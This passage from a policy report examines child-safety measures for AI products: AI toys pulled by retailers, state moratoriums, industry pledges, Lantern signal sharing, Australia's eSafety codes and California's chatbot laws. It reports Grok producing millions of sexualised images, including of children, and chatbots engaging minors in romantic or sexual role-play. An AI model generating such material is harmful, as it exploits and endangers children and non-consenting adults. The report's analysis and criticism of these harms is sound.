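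Mattel's restraint was only partial, though. In 2025, another company's AI robot, Miko 3, offered Mattel content to families who paid $14.99 a month, and sometimes suggested "Barbie Vlogger" to children whose families did not pay. Mattel's brand was therefore helping to sell subscriptions for the robot while Mattel's own AI product was on hold. Mattel also drew political attention despite holding back. In March 2026, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were deceptively marketing age-inappropriate toys, according to the Office of Senator Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026).

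It is hard to say whether the delay protected children. Smaller companies kept selling AI toys, and a carefully designed one from Mattel might have drawn families away from toys like Alilo's bunny. But it would also have made AI toys seem normal to parents who had never considered one.

### Who could act most cheaply?

There are far fewer model suppliers than toymakers, which makes suppliers seem like the obvious place to intervene. Murray and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone. A supplier could ask every new developer whether children will use its product, and test the products of those who say yes. Toys are probably a small part of OpenAI's business, so it would lose little by refusing the worst customers. But Kumma's return suggests that a ban by one supplier mostly sends the toymaker to another. Even if all the large suppliers agreed to refuse a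 toymaker, it could run a model whose weights anyone can download, and no supplier could end its access.

Large retailers are better placed to restrain harmful AI toys than the companies that supply the models. A parent who cannot find an AI bunny on Amazon will probably buy some other toy there, so Amazon loses much less by not selling the bunny than its maker does. The maker also can't get back on the site just by switching to a different model.

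On 23 November 2026 more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests show they are safe. Amazon first gave a general statement about complying with the law. By 3 December it had removed toys from eight brands, including Miko, Curio, Alilo and GoLabs, according to Fairplay. It now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares the new screening to what Amazon might require for fire extinguishers and life jackets. Walmart told Giella that it already blocks AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements.

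Amazon acted even though eBay had not, so fear of losing sales to a rival did not stop it. New laws in two large states were about to restrict these sales, so Amazon had even less to lose by acting early.

Retailers cannot keep AI toys off the market alone. Fairplay says Amazon missed a few, and FoloToy has sold Kumma from its own website. Amazon removed Miko's and Curio's toys along with others that did much worse in PIRG's tests of what toys say. Careful toymakers will be able to return first, and will have a reason to invest in safeguards, only if Amazon's approval depends on test results rather than mainly on paperwork. Amazon has not made its criteria clear, and there is little research to base them on. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had tested few of the proposed safeguards.

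### Moratoriums on sale

California and New York have gone further than the retailers by temporarily banning some AI toys outright. Giella describes both laws.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Length | Four years | Five years |
| Toys covered | Certain AI companion chatbot toys for children under 16 | Certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and younger |
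| In force from | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |

A Pennsylvania bill would impose a three-year moratorium on AI toys, and consumer advocates are urging more states to ban them, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). The federal safety regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, offers weaker protection. When Murray and colleagues wrote, it could not automatically order a recall, and nearly all recalls were voluntary. Bernstein's proposed recall power for AI companions would address the same weakness.

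The moratoriums are the simplest kind of safety floor. They apply to Mattel and FoloToy alike, whichever model a toy uses and wherever the company sells it, although a state will struggle to stop small parcels from foreign websites. They should also push fewer children to other AI products than a ban on chatbots for teenagers would. A four-year-old who doesn't get an AI toy is unlikely to open a ChatGPT account instead, whereas a 14-year-old easily could. The case for a moratorium is therefore strongest for the youngest children, and California's higher age limit probably adds less protection than it seems to.

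Both laws take effect after Christmas 2026. Until they do, shops in the two states can legally sell the toys that the laws will ban.

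## Voluntary commitments, and the company that did not hold back

California and New York used the law to keep AI toys off the market. AI companies can also agree on limits among themselves, and most of the large ones have done so for AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not join them. In the first days of 2026, Grok produced millions of sexualised pictures, including thousands that showed children.

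### The Safety by Design pledge

Two nonprofits organised the agreement: Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed in April 2024. So did Civitai, a site that hosts other people's image models, and Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, joined that July. According to Thorn (2024), all eleven companies accepted the same principles, which cover training, release and monitoring.

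The companies promised to remove abuse imagery from their training data and report what they found. Even without that imagery, a model can combine what it learned from adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, so they promised to address that risk too. They also agreed to test whether their models could produce abuse imagery. AI-generated pictures make it harder for police to find real victims, so the companies agreed to develop ways to mark or detect these pictures.

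Before release, companies would assess each model for child safety and build in safeguards against abusive requests. Companies that host other people's models would try to keep out any models that produce abuse imagery. After release, companies would remove abusive material from their platforms and stop listing tools for making it in their search results. These tools include "nudify" services, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

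The companies also promised to publish their progress, and some of the results are substantial. Thorn (2025) reports that by January 2025 Civitai had detected more than 252,000 prompts that broke its rules, banned 17,436 accounts and removed 183 models optimised for making abuse imagery. But Civitai was still not assessing new models before hosting them, a gap Thorn had pointed out in July 2024. In October 2024 both Civitai and Metaphysic had reported no further progress, citing other priorities, such as Metaphysic's fundraising.

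A year after signing, the larger companies were at very different stages. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual report on all the signers, records that Google found abuse imagery while preparing training data and reported it. Anthropic was still setting up a system to match its data against known abuse images, though its models did not generate pictures. Mistral said it had checked all of its datasets but would not disclose how well its filters worked.

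These are the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not audit. Five companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, referred Thorn to reports they had already published. Companies that answered Thorn's survey could choose whether to let it assess what they still had to do. In the report, Thorn assesses Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic on training data and finds no gaps. Civitai and Invoke could pass this test easily because they train no models of their own.

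Thorn can do little to a company that breaks its promise. It relies on publicity, on standards that outside auditors might one day check, and on advising lawmakers. 404 Media's sceptically titled report on the pledge, *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something*, pointed out that the signers were themselves enabling the images.

Meta's case shows how narrow the pledge is in practice. The pledge's stated aim includes preventing "other sexual harms against children", but Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children until August 2025, 16 months after the company signed. That October, Portnoff and Simpson still listed Meta as a committed company. Most of the pledge's detailed promises concern imagery, so Meta may not have broken any of them by allowing these conversations.

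Thorn does not think voluntary promises are enough either. Its *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, called for shared rules that make child safety "a requirement, not just a choice". The review found that hardly any openly released models carried durable marks identifying their output as AI-generated. Thorn has also led work on a technical standard through the engineering association IEEE, whose working group voted in September 2025 to send a draft to ballot.

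### Lantern and OpenAI's free tools

Offenders often use several services, such as one to meet a child, another to store images and a third to take payment, so each company sees only part of the abuse. Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry association, lets companies that find abuse warn each other by sharing "signals". A signal can be an account name, a web address or a hash (a digital fingerprint of a known image).

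In one case described in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Meta investigated a man after a request from police and shared its findings. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the findings to identify and close 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse imagery. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments without them. Microsoft also acted against several Xbox accounts.

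The table combines figures from that report and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The last three rows include only actions companies took in response to another company's signal.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled | 26 | 31 |
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
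| Pieces of content removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |

More companies shared signals in 2025, but action against accounts fell by more than two-thirds. Companies report these results voluntarily and are still changing how they count them, so the fall may partly reflect poor records. The Tech Coalition also acknowledges that companies have been sharing less account information and that some signals arrive too late to be useful.

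Lantern has stronger powers over its members than Thorn does. Companies sign a legal agreement and must pass a review each year, and one that failed in 2024 had to leave. It lost access to the signals but avoided public embarrassment because the Tech Coalition did not name it. The requirements mainly concern how companies handle sensitive information. Members must investigate a signal before acting on it, but they decide what action to take, and no rule stops them from launching a dangerous product.

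AI companies were largely absent from Lantern at first. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered material in 2025, up from 327 the year before, and all of them came from social media companies. The most common signals were links to nudify services. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* now lists 35 Lantern members, including OpenAI.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had joined, and it released a free tool that detects abuse imagery. Unlike a hash, the tool can recognise an image that nobody has reported before, and it indicates whether AI may have made it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the tool flags 48% fewer images than the company's existing one while finding about as many abusive ones, so human reviewers would have roughly half as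 many to check. At fal, a company that tried the tool early, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse imagery.

Sharing the tool makes restraint cheaper for small companies that could not afford to build their own. Applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides both, according to its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). OpenAI can turn down applicants who don't meet the conditions, but applicants have no obvious way to stop OpenAI from withdrawing the tool.

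OpenAI also added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. ChatGPT interrupts them and directs them to help, and OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. OpenAI didn't need an agreement with its rivals to do this, and it had little reason to fear losing these users.

### Ratings for social media

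A grade that parents can understand might reward companies for protecting teenagers in other ways. In February 2026 Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube said they would be rated on how well they protect teenagers' mental health under Safe Online Standards, a scheme run by the nonprofit Mental Health Coalition. Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system* reports that the scheme has about two dozen standards, covering areas such as product features, content oversight and transparency.

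Dan Reidenberg, who leads the project, said the tech industry had not funded its development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the Mental Health Coalition has worked extensively with Meta, so it matters whether outsiders can check the grades. Antigone Davis, the Meta safety head who objected to romantic characters in 2024, said the standards would help the public "hold companies accountable".

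The scheme's harshest penalty is a bad grade, which a company can avoid by not taking part. A bad grade would hurt a company only if it changed what parents, schools or app stores did. Good ratings could help careful companies win customers by making them easier for families to identify. But this scheme rates social platforms, so it does not help a parent choose between ChatGPT and a companion app.

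A study described by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, found that companies rarely submitted to independent tests and audits, and that protections for children using chatbots were patchy. The charity credited regulation with the progress so far and called for stronger enforcement.

### Grok's image tool

At the end of 2025, xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature on X, the social network. Users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to an account published by LexisNexis. Grok posted the results publicly on X. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, at first joined in by reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, The Daily Aus reports in *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

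The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days.

The Center's figure comes from a random sample of 20,000 images. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised with the help of AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied this share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. The definition was broad and included people in underwear or swimwear. The Center did not look at the prompts or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million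 may therefore show adults who wanted such a picture.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of children, or one every 41 seconds. The estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make the true figure roughly a fifth higher or lower. The low end of that range would still be more than 18,000 images in 11 days. Judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

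A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, covered 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images of people showed them in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The three studies used different definitions and dates, but all found that sexualised images were a large part of the tool's use.

### What xAI had signed, and what its rivals did

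xAI was not one of the eleven companies that signed the Thorn pledge. X had been an active member of Lantern in 2024, and by January 2026 it was a subsidiary of xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). X could therefore have warned other companies about abusers while its own owner supplied a tool that made sexualised pictures of children.

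xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for makers of general AI models. Thorn says the code requires companies to treat child abuse imagery as a systemic risk. But the European Commission could not yet fine AI companies under the rules behind the code in January 2026, so this promise was as hard to enforce as the Thorn pledge.

Even if xAI had signed the pledge, it would not have covered most of the harm, because it concerns only children, who appeared in less than 1% of the estimated 3 million sexualised images. Signing might still have led xAI to test the editing feature before release. A feature that undresses adults on request will predictably undress some teenagers too, unless the company can reliably tell people's ages from photos.

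Some of xAI's larger rivals were becoming more cautious about related features. Meta suspended its AI characters for teenagers that same month, and OpenAI had not launched erotic chat for verified adults by its own December date. Neither decision concerned image editing, so they don't show whether other companies' image tools were safe. But they suggest that Grok's popularity did not set off a general race to offer sexual content.

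For someone who wanted to undress a person in a photo, the closest substitutes for Grok were probably the nudify services that Lantern's members had been reporting. Grok brought the same function to a mainstream social network, where users needed no separate app and the victim's photos were often already online. xAI was not matching a standard feature of OpenAI's or Google's products. Competition in general may have encouraged xAI to launch quickly, but it did not force the company to allow these edits.

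### How regulators responded

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026. A few days later X limited the image feature to paying users, which reduced access but also gave people a reason to subscribe. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), and two days later X added restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress them. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok.

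The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the main question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the network in the EU.

The speed of X's changes suggests that the threat of fines and bans mattered more than any pledge. But public outrage was also growing and may explain some of them. Regulators had imposed no penalty by then. Ofcom confirmed in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* that it had issued no notice finding X or xAI in breach of the law.

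The existing laws also fit poorly, because lawmakers had written them mainly for platforms that carry other people's content. On 3 February Ofcom set out the limits of the UK's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. A regulator can ask whether X did enough about illegal images on its network, but it is more useful to ask whether anyone should offer a tool that makes them.

The EU has since banned AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that lawmakers added it to the EU's AI Act through a package of amendments that took effect in July. The same package postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so lawmakers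 were willing to be stricter on nudification apps even while giving AI companies more time to meet other duties.

The ban sets a minimum safety standard for both mainstream chatbots and obscure nudify services. It will be hardest to enforce against small services based abroad, since they can change names and web addresses. The ban is only days old, so it's too early to tell how many of them will disappear.

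### What rivals may agree on

A government can impose such a rule on every company at once, but companies that privately agreed to the same rule could break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

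Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

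Authorities also worry that companies that agree on a minimum standard may agree not to exceed it. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing anti-pollution equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting this. Chatbot companies could likewise agree on a weak standard for teenagers and promise not to go beyond it, so that none of them would have to compete with a more careful rival.

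The table gives a rough ranking of child-safety agreements by their legal risk in the United States.

| Agreement between rivals | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep child abuse imagery out of AI models | Very low | The material is illegal, so there is no lawful trade to restrain |
| Share signals about offenders, as in Lantern | Low | Each company decides alone whether to close an account |
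| Ask lawmakers together for a binding rule | Low | US law generally protects joint lobbying |
| Submit to outside safety ratings | Fairly low | Companies can still offer what they like |
| Drop romantic role-play or memory for minors | Higher | These are mostly lawful features that attract users |
| Delay new models or fix subscription prices together | Highest | Customers get less choice or pay more |

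A pact to end romantic role-play with minors might survive a court challenge. Its members could argue that children cannot judge the product's risks and that the pact leaves companies free to compete on everything else. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that argument against the cost of years in court. A pact to restrict memory would be harder to defend, because memory also makes a chatbot more useful for schoolwork.

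Companies can face such claims even without a written pact. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed to something, since rivals may independently hold the same opinion. The case is about the pace of AI development rather than children, but it gives lawyers a new reason to keep executives from discussing joint limits.

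Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

For child safety, guidance seems better than a broad exemption, which could also protect agreements like the carmakers'. Regulators could describe acceptable agreements in advance, such as a public minimum standard that any company may exceed. But guidance doesn't normally stop private customers from suing, so cautious companies might still avoid these agreements.

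### Why companies cooperate on abuse imagery

Antitrust law only partly explains why companies cooperate more readily on abuse imagery than on companion features. A much simpler reason is that abuse imagery is illegal and earns a mainstream company almost nothing. A company loses almost nothing by fighting it alone, so even a modest risk of prosecution is enough to make it act, whatever the others do.

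Users turned away by one platform may move to another that doesn't want them either. Character.AI's rivals could gain customers when it turned away teenagers, but Roblox and Discord don't want someone Meta has banned for sharing abuse imagery, and they welcome a warning. Lantern therefore helps companies do what they already want to do, without having to make any of them give up valuable users.

Grok does not fit this pattern perfectly, because xAI had little to gain from illegal images but launched a tool that produced them. The images of children probably came from a permissive feature that was attractive for other reasons. A company may firmly oppose abuse imagery and still resist the limits on adult images that would prevent some of it. Companies find it harder to cooperate on a safeguard when it affects a popular product.

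Companion features are even harder to restrain. They are often lawful, the evidence of harm is less settled, and they attract the users companies want. The limits are also hard to define. Investigators can usually recognise an abuse image, but chatbot companies would have to agree on how warm a chatbot may be, or how much it may remember about a lonely teenager. A company could quietly make its chatbot a little more affectionate than the agreement allowed, and its rivals might take months to prove it.

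Companies that want a common rule can ask for one openly, as Meta did after its settlement with 52 attorneys general. Sandy Hook Promise, a charity that works to prevent gun violence, welcomed Meta's appeal. But the appeal could not bind rivals, whereas a regulator can compel companies to comply with Australia's industry codes.

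## Australia's enforceable industry codes

Australian trade associations help write the rules on what chatbots may show children, and those rules then legally bind every competitor. Nine registered codes cover the online industry, from pornography sites to app stores. The codes for companion chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026.

### How an industry draft becomes binding

The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the industry into sections, such as social media services, search engines and app stores. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), asks trade associations to draft a code for each section. According to its *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), eSafety can register a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". Otherwise eSafety may impose its own standard. It had already done so for some services in an earlier round of rules on illegal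 material, so the associations had reason to take the threat seriously.

According to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, the regulator asked five industry associations for codes in July 2024 and told them in April 2025 that their drafts fell short. The revised drafts did not extend the chatbot rules to companions built into social networks and messaging services. eSafety objected in June 2025, and the final codes cover them. Without that change, a company might have avoided the rules by moving its companions into a messaging app.

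A registered code binds every company in its section that serves people in Australia, including foreign companies and those that belong to no association. xAI could decline to sign the Thorn pledge, but it cannot opt out of an Australian code.

eSafety says it first directs a company to comply, and a company that disobeys risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, the maximum in March 2026. Australian law sets fines in "penalty units", which rose to A$364 each in July, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). That rise is consistent with the newer maximum of A$54.6 million in The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*. The law firm HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) gives only A$9.9 million, which is probably the basic maximum before it is multiplied by five for companies.

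If a company can be fined only for disobeying a direction, it can ignore a code until eSafety notices and then comply without a fine. The codes therefore raise the expected cost *d* mainly for companies that eSafety is likely to investigate. Even the maximum fine is less than three hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. A fine that large could ruin a small app, but the app could leave Australia instead.

### What chatbots must do

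eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) lists the material that chatbots must not generate for under-18s. It covers pornography and highly explicit sexual text, as well as anything that encourages or explains suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Gory or gratuitously violent images and instructions for seriously injuring someone are on the list too.

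Each provider rates the risk that Australian children will generate such material on its service. Providers had until 9 September 2026 to complete the first assessment. For standalone chatbots, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) sets different duties for each level of risk.

| Risk | Main duty |
|---|---|
| High | Check ages and keep under-18s away from the service or the restricted material |
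| Moderate | Do the same, or block the material for everyone and regularly test the model |
| Low | Neither |

A company that sells erotic chat to adults will presumably choose age checks, while one that doesn't can filter restricted material from its chatbot's output and keep its teenage users. Filtering should therefore drive fewer teenagers to other products than Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, says companion chatbots must also provide crisis and mental health information.

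Asking users their age, or banning children in the terms of service, does not count as an adequate age check. Companies can match photo identification, estimate age from a face, check a credit card, ask a parent to confirm a child's age, or use AI to estimate age from other data. OpenAI's age prediction appears to fit the last description, despite its poor test results. Companies must test how well their checks work, but the criteria for an acceptable check do not set a maximum error rate.

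The code for standalone chatbots applies based on what a chatbot can generate, not how its maker describes it, so it can cover a general chatbot such as Grok as well as a companion app such as Nomi. The definition for chatbots inside social networks and messaging services is narrower and covers only features "designed to simulate personal relationships", as distinct from productivity assistants. Meta could argue that its general assistant falls outside this definition, even though the assistant has engaged in sexual role-play with minors' accounts.

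### Four companion apps answer the regulator

On 24 March 2026, two weeks after the codes took effect, eSafety published a report on four companion services: Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. It had sent them legal notices on 16 October 2025, asking about their safeguards between July and September. It sent the notices under a scheme separate from the codes, the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which sets out the steps the government expects online services to take. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, companies that receive one must answer or risk penalties. eSafety (2026) counted 35 such notices across the online industry since early 2022.

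The table combines the companies' answers with a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, both from eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
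| Share of AI models with no check for requests for new child abuse material | 0% | 22% | 33% | 44% |

None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users giving their own age, and Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age. Nomi, which had seven employees, suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for child abuse material. Chub AI did not check what its models produced and relied only on picking models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content.

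eSafety ran no technical tests of its own, so the report is more reliable on missing safeguards than on working ones. A company has little reason to invent the admission that it employs no safety staff, but it may overstate how well its filters work. Character.AI gave the best answers of the four. Yet its characters had the worst results in the crisis tests by Liao and colleagues the following year. Chai's answers were also hard to reconcile with eSafety's finding about self-harm, because Chai said it switched such conversations to a model that offered "resources and de-escalation".

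Inman Grant has since called for regulators to have the power and skills to examine AI systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work.

In the survey, 4% of teenagers who had used an AI assistant or companion said it had chatted with them about kissing or sex, and 3% said it had shared a sexual image or video. If eSafety repeated these questions after the codes had been in force for a year, it could see whether children's experience had changed. The results would cover assistants as well as companions, which matters because 79% of the children had used at least one of the two but only 8% had used a companion.

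### Did the small apps comply?

All four companies made changes. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s. Chai ended free access, Nomi promised better age checks, and Chub AI blocked Australian users. eSafety welcomed these changes, including Chub AI's departure.

Australia was at most partly responsible for these changes. Character.AI's ban covered teenagers everywhere, and the company was under pressure from American lawsuits when it announced the ban. Chub AI's withdrawal is more likely to have been a response to Australian regulation, but the notice cannot have caused it, because eSafety's own report dates the block to 1 October 2025, 15 days before it sent the notices. The codes may still have influenced the decision, since eSafety had registered the chatbot rules three weeks before the block.

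Chai told eSafety that it was not providing free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect, so the codes very probably prompted that change. But a subscription is a poor substitute for an age check, because children who can pay still get in unless Chai also checks who holds the card. Nomi's promise had no published date.

A small company loses little by leaving the Australian market. Based on the survey, about 10,000 Australian children had ever used Chub AI. Other countries whose markets are too large to abandon will struggle to make companies leave, but companies there would have more reason to comply.

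Four apps are too few to show whether small foreign companies generally comply, and children who leave one of them can try hundreds of others. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 102 adult users of role-play companions in Australia for *Beyond Her*. Character.AI accounted for 33.1% of the use participants reported, Chai for 7.9%, and "Others" for 38.6%. These figures suggest that Australians already use many companions that eSafety's report did not examine, though teenagers may choose differently.

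The codes also make some allowance for small companies. Duties should be proportionate to a provider's size and capacity, and age checks apply only where they are "technically feasible and reasonably practicable". A company with seven employees therefore does not have to match Google's safety budget, but a child who moves from a large service to a tiny one may get less protection.

eSafety can partly compensate through companies that are easier to find. App stores had until 9 September 2026 to put certain age checks in place for apps rated 18+, and Apple announced stricter checks in Australia that February. An app maker in another country may ignore eSafety's letters but still need Apple to distribute its app. This gives app stores a role similar to Amazon's in the market for AI toys, except that a child can also reach many chatbots through a web browser.

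eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) puts chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material among its first enforcement priorities. The Educator reports that eSafety has been requiring providers to demonstrate compliance. Under the code for standalone chatbots, however, the first formal compliance reports are not due until at least March 2027. Until then, outsiders will have little systematic evidence on the companies that stayed.

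### Privacy, self-regulation and evasion

Age checks raise a privacy problem because a service that wants to keep children out has to check adults too. eSafety says companies must follow privacy law, need not ask for government identification and have no duty to share users' information with the government. The codes also direct companies to weigh the effect on privacy when they choose a method. But matching photo identification remains acceptable, so a company can still require it. Users who object may move to a service that asks for less, which gives companies a reason to choose less intrusive, and perhaps less accurate, checks.

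Critics can also object that companies should not write their own rules. eSafety describes the codes as written "by industry, for industry", but points to the public consultation and to its power to refuse a weak draft. Its record supports this defence, since it rejected the first drafts and got companion features added. Industry's influence still shows in the final codes, however. Under one clause, it may sometimes be appropriate for a company to take no steps at all to implement a measure. The company has to show that its choice was reasonable, but eSafety may have to argue in court about what counts as reasonable.

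The third objection is that children will get around the rules. They can borrow a parent's card or use a VPN, a service that makes a phone appear to be in another country. Before Chub AI left Australia, it told Australians who searched for some of its companions: "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN".

eSafety accepts that no regulation will prevent every harm and says it will pursue systemic failures, not individual children who slip through. The codes likewise say that evasion by some users does not prove that a company's checks were inadequate. This is a reasonable standard for companies that try. A 10-year-old who stumbles on a sexual chatbot gains a good deal from even a modest barrier. The barrier will do less for a 16-year-old who is determined to return to a favourite character.

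### From content to design

Even if companies complied fully, most of the features that draw teenagers to AI companions would remain. The codes restrict explicit sexual role-play but not declarations of love, constant agreement, memory or pleas to stay. They were meant to extend the age ratings used for films and games to new services, and those ratings do not cover affection.

Deng and colleagues offer some evidence that this gap matters. Adults in their study chatted with role-play characters for a week and then stopped for a week. Those who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety often felt better while chatting, but their moods fluctuated more and some had worse symptoms of depression afterwards. The study had no group that went without a companion, so the chatbots may not have caused the decline. Still, the study suggests that a conversation can pass a content filter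 and leave someone worse off.

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code takes a different approach. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote it and has expected online services likely to attract children to follow it since September 2021. Its 15 standards on the use of children's data include high privacy settings by default, limits on profiling and a ban on nudging children to give up their privacy. The code carries no fines of its own, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it has obeyed data protection law, which does carry fines.

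Several large platforms changed their products in the weeks before that date. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for teenagers, and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening. The timing suggests that the code had some influence, though American lawmakers were pressing the same companies. Companies introduced many of these changes well beyond Britain, which shows that a rule in one country can alter a product elsewhere.

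Its effect on chatbots is less clear. In October 2023 the regulator warned Snap that it might have to stop offering My AI in the UK because it had apparently failed to assess the privacy risks to children properly. Snap wrote a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 with the chatbot still available. Data protection law can apply to a standalone chatbot that collects children's data, but the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover many of these chatbots. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act covers them only if they let users interact with each other, search the internet or generate pornography.

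Australia is also starting to regulate more than content. Its parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The version the lower house approved in October covered chatbot conduct that both "simulates emotional intimacy" and fosters a child's dependence in place of human relationships, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that this would not stop children from using chatbots.

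If that wording survived the upper house, eSafety will have to prove dependence as well as intimacy, which is much harder than recognising pornography. But companies will have more reason to be careful. *Australia chatbot liability* (Called It, 2026) reports that users can sue under the new law and that fines reach 5% of revenue or A$109.2 million, twice the current maximum under the codes. For Meta, 5% of worldwide revenue in 2025 would have been about $10 billion.

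## California's companion chatbot laws

Australia's codes restricted what chatbots could show children but left most companion features unrestricted. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, required even less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 and vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, which limits how long children can chat and how affectionate a chatbot can be. OpenAI had lobbied against AB 1064 but asked him to sign SB 1119.

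### SB 243 sets a low floor

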